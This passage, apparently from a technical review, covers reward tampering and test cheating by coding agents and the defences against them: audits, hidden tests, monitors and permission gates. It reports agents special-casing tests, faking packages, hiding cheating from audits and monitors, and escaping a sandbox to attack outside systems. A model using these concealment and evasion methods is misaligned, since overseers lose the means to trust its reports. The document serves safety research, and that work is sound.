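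These assumptions are hard to meet for a coding agent. If the company's release software relies on the same test program that produces the reward, that program affects the world directly, and the first remedy is no longer guaranteed to work. Rewarding a language model's beliefs would require a reliable way to read them from its internals. Everitt and colleagues left the development of practical training methods from these designs to later work.

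### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that fits standard training more easily. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the score received.

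Suppose the billing agent can either repair the function, which the supervisor rates 1, or inflate the scoring system, which the supervisor rates 0. Inflating adds 10 to whatever score comes back. At this stage of training, the agent picks each action half the time.

| | Repair the function | Inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's true rating | 1 | 0 |
| Average score when the rating concerns the action taken | 1 | 10 |
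| Average score when the rating concerns an independent action | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the agent earns extra reward by inflating the score. With independent actions, half of all ratings are inflated regardless of the action being rated, so both averages rise by 5 and the repair's average remains higher by 1.

The general proof takes one line. Write π(*k*) for the probability that the agent asks about action *k*, δ(*k*) for the true rating and *c* for the amount added by tampering. Training adjusts the model, on average, by

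E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)]

∇log π(*k*) is the direction of adjustment that makes *k* more likely. The last term splits into two factors because *c* depends on the action taken, which the agent chose independently of *k*. The second factor is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. Tampering therefore does not change the average adjustment.

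This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering, provided that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. The proof fails if the agent rewrites the scoring system to give 10 only to proposals for inflating the score, and there is nothing to learn from if the agent replaces every rating with a constant. The supervisor also has to foresee the long-term effects of an action, because training uses only the immediate rating.

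Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The simulation stored feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agents could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
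| Ratings of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with immediate ratings. Making the two actions independent then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The remaining cases were probably accidental bumps. The ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was much better informed than a person would usually be.

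The detector's failure supports the wider argument for changing incentives. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Tests on language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Training rewards each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, regardless of the actual later results. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

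In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made the code trivial to write. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

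In another experiment, the model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode applicants' nationalities in its notes to hide them from the monitor. MONA prevented this without improving the monitor.

Both language-model tasks had only two steps, far fewer than most coding jobs. The method also can't stop a cheat that takes a single step. If the billing agent special-cases the tests in one edit and the overseer approves, training will reward the edit. Farquhar and colleagues add that an overseer who never learns from outcomes will fail to reward good strategies that people don't understand. They did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems, because the risks it addresses were still limited.

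### Audits when the agent can conceal

Farquhar and colleagues describe the usual response to cheating as patching, in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward to discourage it. Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement. In Gary Becker's 1968 model, the expected penalty deters an offence when it exceeds the gain. Inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough, but people's limited wealth restricts how far fines can replace inspection.

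The economists Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that an AI developer can set penalties of any size because it writes the training objective. But the developer still has to rely on evidence that the agent may be able to alter. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to spend hiding it, for example by rewriting its command history. The developer commits in advance to a random audit.

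Rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent cannot find out before it acts whether an audit will take place, and the developer can increase the penalty beyond loss of the task's reward. If an agent gains more from the violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, no audit rate or penalty will deter every type.

More frequent audits can also make the remaining violations harder to find. They deter some agents, but those that still break the rules have more reason to hide it, so auditors can end up catching a smaller share of them.

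### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a forged pass gains the billing agent 10 points of reward, the penalty if an audit finds evidence is 100, and honest work earns 0. Concealment costs the agent 2 and cuts the chance that the evidence survives from 1 to 0.3. If the company audits a share *p* of jobs, the agent can expect

open violation: 10 − 100*p*

concealed violation: 10 − 2 − 0.3 × 100*p* = 8 − 30*p*

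| Audit rate | Open violation | Concealed violation | Best choice for the agent | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 7.4 | Open violation | 2% |
| 3% | 7 | 7.1 | Concealed violation | 0.9% |
| 20% | −10 | 2 | Concealed violation | 6% |
| 30% | −20 | −1 | Honest work | None to catch |

Raising the audit rate from 2% to 3% makes concealment worthwhile for the agent, and the company catches fewer than half as many violations as before. A 20% rate is enough to fully deter open violations, but the agent still gains 2 by cheating and hiding it.

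In Gans and Holden's model, the audit rate needed to deter a violation is the agent's net gain, divided by the probability that the evidence survives and then by the penalty. The company needs the highest rate that any type of violation requires. An open violation gains 10 points, its evidence always survives, and the penalty is 100 points, so the required rate is 10%. Concealment lowers the gain to 8 points and the probability of survival to 0.3, which raises the required rate to about 26.7%, so the company has to audit at least that share of jobs. If the agent can't alter the log, the evidence always survives and concealment only loses the agent 2 points. Any rate above 10% then deters violations, including 20%, and the company can cut well over half of its audits.

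Multiplying the penalty by ten lowers the threshold to about 2.7%. But if concealment destroys all the evidence, the agent gains 8 from a concealed violation regardless of the audit rate or penalty.

The company then has to reward honesty more. If the agent earns 5 points for honestly reporting that it could not fix the bug, it gains less by cheating, and with the original 0.3 chance of survival the threshold falls from 26.7% to 10%. A credit of more than 8 points would make honesty better than cheating even if concealment destroyed all the evidence, provided the company audited often enough to deter open violations. The credit can't be too large, though. If a real fix earns 10 points and the agent has a 40% chance of finding one, trying earns 4 points on average, so an agent that can get 5 for giving up will do so at once.

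Hochberg (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Fixed or just hidden?*, which draws on evolutionary theory to treat each penalty as a form of selection. In this model, when developers penalise the cheating they catch, a system that expects to manage the task honestly may return to honest work, but one that doubts it can may only hide its cheating. When a task is unsolvable and both cheating and concealment take little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment. Withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task cannot be solved, does not always encourage concealment.

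### Keeping the draw secret

A random audit is a weaker deterrent if the agent can find out beforehand whether it will happen. Suppose the billing agent can give up 1 point to learn this. It then cheats only on jobs that nobody will audit, and expects to gain (1 − *p*) × 10 − 1 points. That stays positive until the audit rate reaches 90%, and a larger penalty makes no difference because the agent never incurs it. Gans and Holden prove more generally that deterrence requires a minimum audit rate, which does not fall as the penalty rises. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates first.

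This information may be easy to get. *Blindfold* (2026) reports that, in the agent systems tested, the draw leaked to the agent without any effort on its part, and an agent told what to look for could defeat the audit. Making a separate draw for each tool call fixed the problem. For the billing fix, the record-keeper can wait until the agent has submitted its work before making the draw.

The company also has to limit resubmissions. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that at a 10% audit rate, the loss from being caught must be at least 9 times the gain from escaping to deter cheating. If a cheater has five hidden, independent attempts and needs only one to escape the audit, the required loss rises to 99,999 times the gain.

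### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their task was to exploit particular vulnerabilities and submit the secret strings, called flags, that they found. According to Gans and Holden, many agents had already obtained the flags by unauthorised means, but they kept attacking other systems to look for ways to defeat a check on how they got them. The benchmark's public description had led them to expect this check, but OpenAI's grader didn't include one.

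The model explains much of this. No OpenAI model had solved most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, and agents got no credit for stopping. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which would only deny them credit for the task. Trying to cheat was therefore never worse than giving up, and agents that thought they were already disqualified expected no further penalty. Since OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, learning how it worked was also worthwhile.

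The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden attribute the failures to the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw, both of which OpenAI controlled. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident, adds that agents have every reason to attack an audit they believe in and can reach. OpenAI never carried out an audit, but it still had the disadvantages of a credible one.

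### Why barriers are still useful

All these results describe what training rewards, and a trained model may behave differently. Everitt and colleagues say they address only the goal set by the training process, not whether the resulting model pursues it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that, although their method removes one incentive to cheat, a model may have picked up the tendency elsewhere in its training.

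Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of their apple-collecting agents with the same feedback, but only one version included a correction for how often the agent asked about each action. That version tampered in 12% of episodes, and the other in 19%. A developer who knew only the feedback could not have predicted the difference.

Language models are even harder to predict. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) finds too little evidence about their behaviour to apply existing economic models to them just by changing the labels, and notes doubts about whether they have stable preferences at all. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) try to design rewards that bring out honest behaviour without assuming that the designer knows what an agent prefers or can do, but their framework still needs an agent that responds to rewards.

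The Hugging Face incident raised the same doubt for Gans. In *It's worse* (2026), a post written before his paper with Holden, he argued that some of the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group, although nothing in their known rewards favoured this. He said game theory had no explanation for it. The later paper explains the cheating and concealment better than this apparent self-sacrifice. Gans and Holden also warn in it that a nominal penalty may not change which action an agent prefers, and that an agent may give up nothing to conceal its actions if it uses the developer's computers to do so. Experiments are needed to show whether real models respond to the threat of an audit as the theory predicts.

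A file permission doesn't depend on what the agent learned in training, and a company can inspect it in a way that it can't inspect a trained model's incentives. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that an agent has no incentive to cheat, since an agent that hides its cheating would look the same.

Audits still need barriers. In the illustration, a 20% audit rate deters forgery only if the agent can't destroy the evidence, so the log must be somewhere the agent can't write to. The agent must also be unable to read the audit schedule or change the program that applies the penalty. Incentives can make the agent less likely to test these barriers, because an agent that earns credit for admitting that it couldn't fix the rounding error has less to gain from searching the sandbox for a way out.

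## Checking the outcome when permitted writes can mislead

A coding agent's job is to change the source code, so no permission rule can keep it out of that code. This is the strongest reason for checking the work itself. Suppose the billing agent can't find the rounding error, so it adds a line that returns the right total only for the invoice in the failing test. The build service runs the protected tests on a frozen copy of the code, all 42 pass, and the service signs an accurate receipt. Customers still get wrong invoices, even though every entry in the log is true.

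Protected records and better incentives can prevent forged passes, but a wrong fix can still pass a real test run, with probability *a*. If the agent special-cases the tests in half of the jobs where it fails to fix the bug, *a* is about 50%. A pass then raises the chance that the fix is real from 50% to only 66%, even if the log is completely accurate. Blocking forgery could even raise *a*, because an agent that can't edit the log may special-case the tests instead.

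### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

On an ordinary task, a pass doesn't reveal whether the agent solved the problem or worked around the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed this doubt by giving agents tasks with no honest way to pass. They started with LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. A language model then changed the tests to contradict the written task in one of two ways:

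- A *one-off* change replaces one expected answer. If the correct answer is 4, the test now demands 5.
- A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the same input has to produce both 4 and 5.

The researchers instructed agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. A correct program fails the changed tests, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat, and nobody has to judge individual cases. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also ran the changed tests on the original human fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either passed.

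Agents cheated in four ways:

| Cheat | How it works | Do read-only tests prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | The agent changes the expected answer | Yes |
| Overloading comparison | The code returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with | No |
| Recording extra state | The code counts how often a test has called it and gives a different answer the second time | No |
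| Special-casing | The code recognises the test's input and returns the answer the test demands | No |

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. Cheating was rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off version.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still cheat. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, built similar tasks from SWE-bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of them. One task explicitly asked for a defence against attackers hijacking a user's session, but the changed test conflicted with that defence, so the agent removed it and reported that all tests passed. These rates come from tasks with no honest solution, so we can infer little from them about how often agents cheat when they can do the work.

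Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it can't see. But agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, honest performance rose again. This restriction helped most with the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, which edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods more than 14% of the time, so they had ways to pass without editing the tests.

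Some models cheated far less when they could end a task by flagging it for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. GPT-5's cheating also depended on how its instructions were worded. On the short conflicting problems, it cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report faulty tests.

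### Fake packages that make the tests pass

An agent can also get a false pass by changing the software that a program depends on. Most programs need packages, which are code that other people wrote. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied agents that install a program's packages and get its tests running. Each test project needed one package that the agents couldn't obtain honestly, for example because it was on a company server they couldn't reach. Any pass was therefore a cheat, as in *ImpossibleBench*.

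Agents usually wrote a fake package with the missing package's name and just enough code to satisfy the tests. In Matter's final experiments without extra safeguards, two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, each produced a false pass in 15 of 16 runs. In earlier runs, both systems mostly marked such results as successes. SetupX did so despite having a read-only agent that verifies the work and two more that act as prosecutor and judge.

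Running the tests again did not expose the fakes. Matter tested each final result in a fresh container with no network access, but the result included the fake packages the agent had left behind. The tests passed again, which is how Matter identified the cheats.

In another project, a test checked a signature made with a secret key that the agent did not have. The agent looked for the key, tried to guess it, and then made one up. It wrote a package that returned the invented key and changed the test's expected signature to match. The package and the test now matched each other but not the real service.

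A rule in SetupX's instructions forbidding fake packages had a limited effect. The agent still wrote them in 15 of 24 runs with the rule, compared with all 16 runs without it. Some agents quoted the rule and then described the fake as part of the normal set-up.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test other remedies. On its own, a tool for reporting problems made no difference, and neither of the two models tested used it. Adding an explicit ban and automatically ending the run after a report eliminated the cheating in all 16 runs for each model. The same combination worked in SetupX once reporting was a tool call like any other. In Repo2Run, it worked only after Matter also replaced the repeated instructions to make the tests pass. The samples are small and based on two kinds of missing package, but they support the case for rewarding honest reports of failure.

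### Three ways to check a fix

A company can rerun the tests, use tests the agent has never seen, or have a person or another model review the changes. The table covers cases where the billing fix is wrong and the agent has hidden this in one of five ways.

| How the agent hides the failure | Known tests rerun on a copy | Hidden tests | Review of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges a test log | Caught | Caught | Missed, unless the reviewer runs the code |
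| Weakens a test | Caught if the rerun uses the original tests | Caught | Usually caught |
| Special-cases the known tests | Missed | Caught if the hidden invoices trigger the bug | Often caught |
| Writes a fake package | Missed if the copy includes the fake | Caught if the tests need something the fake lacks | Caught if the reviewer checks where packages came from |
| Limits the fault to very rare invoices | Missed | Usually missed | Sometimes caught |

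### Running the work again

A rerun's reliability depends on the copy it uses. The company should make the copy after stopping the agent and every program it started, put it in a clean environment with the protected tests and settings, and install packages from an approved source instead of copying the agent's. Installing packages this way would keep out a fake package that the agent had installed in its sandbox. But the agent could still put one in the source folder, which it needs to be able to write to.

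A full rerun may be impractical for work such as training an AI model, which can take weeks. *SciCheck* (2026) considers researchers who partly fabricate the statistics they submit from training runs. The forger takes statistics from a real run and adds noise of the usual size. Three detectors given only the submitted numbers did little better than chance. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, they rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time.

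The remedy is to rerun a few randomly chosen segments. If a share *s* of the run is fabricated and the checker repeats *k* segments, the chance of missing the fraud is at most

(1 − *s*)^*k*

If the checker tests ten segments, a run that is half fabricated goes undetected about 0.1% of the time, while one that is only a tenth fabricated can go undetected up to 35% of the time. The checker has to choose the segments after receiving the results, for the same reason that a company has to keep its audit draw secret.

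### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are useful because special-cased code usually works only for the cases its author has seen. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the difference. Coding agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. For a database program, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, and a hidden test might do all three at once. The benchmark's measure of cheating is

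gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

A gap can also arise innocently, when an honest programmer handles every visible case correctly but overlooks an unusual one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore doesn't treat a failed hidden test alone as evidence of cheating. It also looks for values copied from the visible tests, or for code that always returns a fixed answer.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways of detecting cheating, which are hidden tests, an AI judge, and a program that looks for edited test files. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

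Hidden tests are still useful to the billing company, which mainly wants to know whether the invoices are right. A fix that fails on new invoices is unacceptable whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. Similarly, NIST considers an AI evaluation result invalid if the model used a solution the evaluator did not intend, whether or not the model understood that it was unintended.

The number of hidden tests a company needs depends on how common the remaining errors are. Suppose the agent's fix still gets one invoice in a hundred wrong. Testing 100 random invoices would miss the error 37% of the time, and testing 500 would miss it 0.7% of the time. But if the fault affects one invoice in a million, testing 500 would miss it about 99.95% of the time. A deceptive agent could hide a fault by choosing a trigger this rare.

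Hidden tests also become less reliable if the agent can submit repeatedly and see which ones failed, because it can gradually work out what they contain. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The company can limit what the agent learns by revealing only whether the fix passed and by replacing tests after use.

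### Review by people and other models

A reviewer can notice a suspicious special case, such as "if the invoice number is 1047, return £10.46", without finding an invoice that triggers it. But cheats in large projects are often less obvious. When Zhong and colleagues had AI models look for cheating in agents' transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of the cheats on the short problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

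Agents sometimes gave a plausible excuse for cheating. One task asked an agent to stop a program from using two outdated setting names, but the changed test required the program to prefer one of them. The agent kept the old behaviour and described this as backward compatibility, so that existing users' settings would still work. Claude Opus 4 accepted the explanation, although the change contradicted the task. Because an agent's explanation can sway a reviewer, it may be better to judge the code against the original request before reading the explanation.

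A company can also check its tests before the agent starts. In Biyani and Dvijotham's system, one AI agent turns the written task into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into a formal version. The proof checker Lean then determines whether the two conflict, and if they do, it produces a proof that anyone can verify.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved a conflict in 51.1% of the altered SWE-bench tasks. It wrongly found no conflict in 8.1%, compared with 39.8% for an AI judge, but it reached no conclusion in about a third. It also raised false alarms on 6.0% of unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judge.

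The proof covers only the formal versions of the task and tests, and a model may have translated either one wrongly. Auditors who checked 60 proofs by hand judged 52 faithful to the original tasks and tests. The company can use this check to remove faulty tests that an agent could pass only by cheating, but not to find out whether a finished fix works.

### The limits of each kind of verifier

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models judges verifiers by three qualities. A *scalable* verifier needs few enough resources to run on many jobs. A *faithful* one measures what the user wants, not just a narrow substitute. A *robust* one stays accurate when an agent tries to exploit it.

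| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | Covers only a small part of what the user wants | Relatively |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The Qwen team found weaknesses in every verifier it tried. When AI judges scored web pages from the source code and screenshots, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that scored the pages by clicking through them in a browser avoided this, because extra code raised the score only if it improved how the page worked.

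Users know best what they want, but they rarely say whether they got it. In more than 500,000 rounds of conversation between professional developers and a coding assistant, 3.5% of the developers' follow-up messages were positive and 20% were negative. The rest were neutral, often because the developer had moved on to the next request. A special-cased billing fix might also get a neutral response until a customer complained.

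Large projects with no complete set of tests need a more flexible verifier, so the Qwen team used an AI agent to inspect them. At first it often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions and missed that the whole program wouldn't start. With better instructions, it picked the best of several projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. More detailed rules then lowered this to 59.6%.

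During training on SWE-bench-style tasks, the team also used a monitor that checked each agent's commands, edits and network requests and penalised suspicious actions, such as looking up the original fix online. Attempts that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of all attempts, while those that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

These figures probably overstate the improvement. The same monitor applied the penalties and counted the cheats, so some of the "clean" passes may be cheats it missed. The Qwen team kept adding new patterns to the monitor for this reason. The team concludes that a fixed verifier will not stay reliable as models improve, so verifiers have to improve with them.

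### An honest camera and a staged scene

Special-casing and fake packages are examples of a more general problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might involve tampering with the camera or letting a thief replace the diamond with a fake.

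If the diamond is a fake, a company could have a perfectly working camera, sign every frame, and store the video where nobody could alter it, and still have only a recording of a piece of glass. Everitt and colleagues would describe doctoring the camera as input tampering, but here the camera accurately records a staged scene. Similarly, the billing tests correctly report that the special-cased function returned the expected total.

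Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all, and it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They propose asking the AI system what it knows instead. If it accurately predicts what a doctored camera will show, it has probably worked out that someone will tamper with the camera.

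The difficulty is training the system to answer honestly. People can label simple cases in which they know what happened, and then train a component, called the reporter, to give the same answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A *direct translator* reports what the system itself has worked out.
- A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened, which includes all the training cases if the labels are correct. When a fake is good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map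 an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code is correct. It will then approve code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

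The theorem covers training that uses only feedback on behaviour and does not favour some equally capable agents over others. If the evaluator would make a mistake in any situation outside the training data, this training cannot guarantee an honest agent. If the evaluator also makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in all situations will be dishonest.

The first result shows that a risk exists but not how likely it is. Training may still produce an honest agent, but nobody can be certain of this from its behaviour in training. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for further research.

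### Looking for tampering inside the model

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues had already tried to use a model's internals in this way in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They studied cases in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. When all the measurements are positive, the case is a *real positive* if the result is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad.

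One of their examples is a function that should add two numbers. The tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. A function that doubles the first number and ignores the second passes both tests but returns 2 for 1 + 5.

Roger and colleagues built four sets of such cases, involving program correctness, code that guards a simulated diamond, stories about an AI trying to meet a profit target, and edited texts. In each set, the true result was known only for simple cases. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained small classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity to separate real positives from fake ones. They trained one probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that something has interfered with at least one of them.

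The best methods beat simple alternatives on most of the sets. On the program correctness set, which was closest to a real coding job, the simple alternatives beat the new methods, none of which came near a classifier trained on the true answers. The language model used for that set was small even for 2023 and had trouble predicting which tests would pass, so a stronger model might contain more useful information. The researchers also wrote the fake positives into the data instead of collecting them from an agent that was trying to deceive.

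### Protecting the checks

Defenders of write restrictions reply that an outcome check is reliable evidence only if the agent can't control its inputs or its result. Suppose hidden tests reduce the share of bad fixes that pass from 50% to 5%. If nobody can forge the result, a pass raises the chance that the fix is real from 50% to 95%. If the agent can write to the file that holds the result and forges a pass after half of its failures, the share of bad fixes that pass rises to about 52%, and a pass raises the chance that the fix is real to only 64%.

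The company also has to control what the agent can read. Hidden tests are useless if a copy remains in an old version of the project. The Qwen team had removed later versions from its training projects so that agents couldn't find the official fix there, but agents still searched the project's history in 21% of runs. They tampered with the tests in about 4% of runs and with the test software in about 8%. Runs with tampering passed less often than average, which suggests the protections helped, although agents may also have tampered more on difficult tasks. Runs in which agents retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

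Reviewers also need evidence that the agent under review cannot alter. If the billing agent writes the list of changes, it can leave out the special case, so the company's own software should compare the submitted code with the original. A reviewing agent needs its own restrictions as well. The Qwen team's reviewer sometimes repaired the code before scoring it, ran the tests that the first agent had written, or made excuses for tests that failed. If a reviewer had a read-only copy of the fix and could write its own tests separately, it could not repair the code it was judging, though it could still make excuses for failed tests.

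## Dispute: can every write and every event be covered?

A reviewer's read-only copy, like any other restriction on writing, works only if the software that enforces it detects every attempt to write. Logs and receipts have the same weakness, because a record-keeper cannot store or sign an event that never reaches it. Researchers disagree about whether a real system can capture every write and event. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes audit records that are "complete by construction", because the software that makes each decision also produces the evidence for it. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signing cannot show that an agent's own log is complete.

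Both positions can be right, because the architecture is meant to record every decision its control software makes, whereas the proof is about every action the agent takes. An action that never reaches the control software produces no decision to record. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many actions can bypass the software.

### Access to a tool and authority for an action

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents handle payments. A "capability gate" here controls which tools an agent can use and is unrelated to unforgeable tokens.

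The audit, published in June 2026, followed tool calls through fixed versions of the public source code, from the model's output to the point where they take effect. At that point, Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check on the values in the call, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, that would block the call if anything was wrong. All three products controlled access to tools, but none had such a check by default, so none separated access to a tool from authority for a particular action.

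LangChain and LlamaIndex run the tool the model names with the values it supplies. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not whether the agent may pay that account. Stripe's toolkit can also limit the types of action and the scope of the access key, but within those limits its public code passes on the amounts and customers the model supplies without checking them. In the billing example, such a framework would let the agent use a file-writing tool without checking whether the file was source code or the test settings.

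Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the gap with a simulated payment system. LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. A separate checker, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

These findings concern default settings, and developers can add the missing check themselves. A single researcher did the audit, which did not cover Stripe's remote server. The audit shows that a company can't assume its framework provides coverage, but it doesn't show that coverage is impossible.

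### How far a gate can reach

Adding an approval step does not always solve the problem. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which let a person approve an action before it happens. In all five, when an agent requested two actions at once and one was waiting for approval, the other could take effect during the pause, before a refusal could stop it. With real models and unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs designed to test for it. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear.

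Khan also provides some of the best evidence that coverage is achievable. A program called SoundGate runs outside the framework and has to release each action before it takes place. It blocked every violation Khan had measured, on all six frameworks, and added about a millisecond per write. This works only if every action goes to the gate, and there are several ways to arrange that:

| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
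|---|---|---|
| Developers wrap each tool in code that calls the gate | The wrapped tools | Any tool a developer forgets |
| A scanner looks for unwrapped calls in the source code | Direct calls to functions on its list | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside other people's packages |
| The operating system blocks network connections except to the gate | All network traffic from the confined program | File writes and communication between programs on the same machine |
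| The operating system also restricts file writes and local communication | Those channels too, if the company configures each one | Flaws in the operating system, and programs that gain extra privileges |

If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions go unchecked. With the operating system's restrictions in place, the tool fails with an error the first time somebody uses it, so the developer finds out about the mistake.

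Khan's main tests involved network actions, such as sending email or taking a payment. A coding agent mostly changes files, so file restrictions matter more for the billing fix. In one test, Khan used a Linux feature called Landlock to allow writes only inside a chosen folder. A write the gate had released into that folder succeeded, and unapproved writes elsewhere failed.

Khan also verified a mathematical model of the gate's core and found no differences between it and the deployed code over 12 million operations. Like the seL4 proof, this verification depends on assumptions it does not prove, including the reference monitor's requirement that nothing can bypass the check.

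A gate can also intercept a call without detecting what it does. *Metis* (2026) points out that different tools can have the same effect but go through different checks, and argues that a gate should report which routes it covers. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, found an example while building a system that records permission decisions for coding agents. A rule against writing to a folder of secrets worked with Claude Code's file-writing tool, which lists the file path separately, but missed the equivalent request in OpenAI Codex's format, where the path was inside a larger block of text.

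### Indirect influence on the record-keeper

An agent that can't write to a log may still be able to change something the record-keeper depends on, such as a setting or a software library. Suppose the record-keeper for the billing fix reads the test output using a library loaded from the project folder. The agent can edit that folder, so it can influence what the record-keeper writes to the log without writing to it directly.

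To find such dependencies, the company can work backwards from the log, listing everything that can change it, then everything that can change those things, until it finds nothing new. For example, the record-keeper can change the log, the record-keeper's settings and libraries can change how it behaves, and the package installer can change those libraries. The log is safe only if the agent can't write to anything on the list. Mellafe Zuvic similarly requires that no part of a permission policy come from a model's output, even indirectly.

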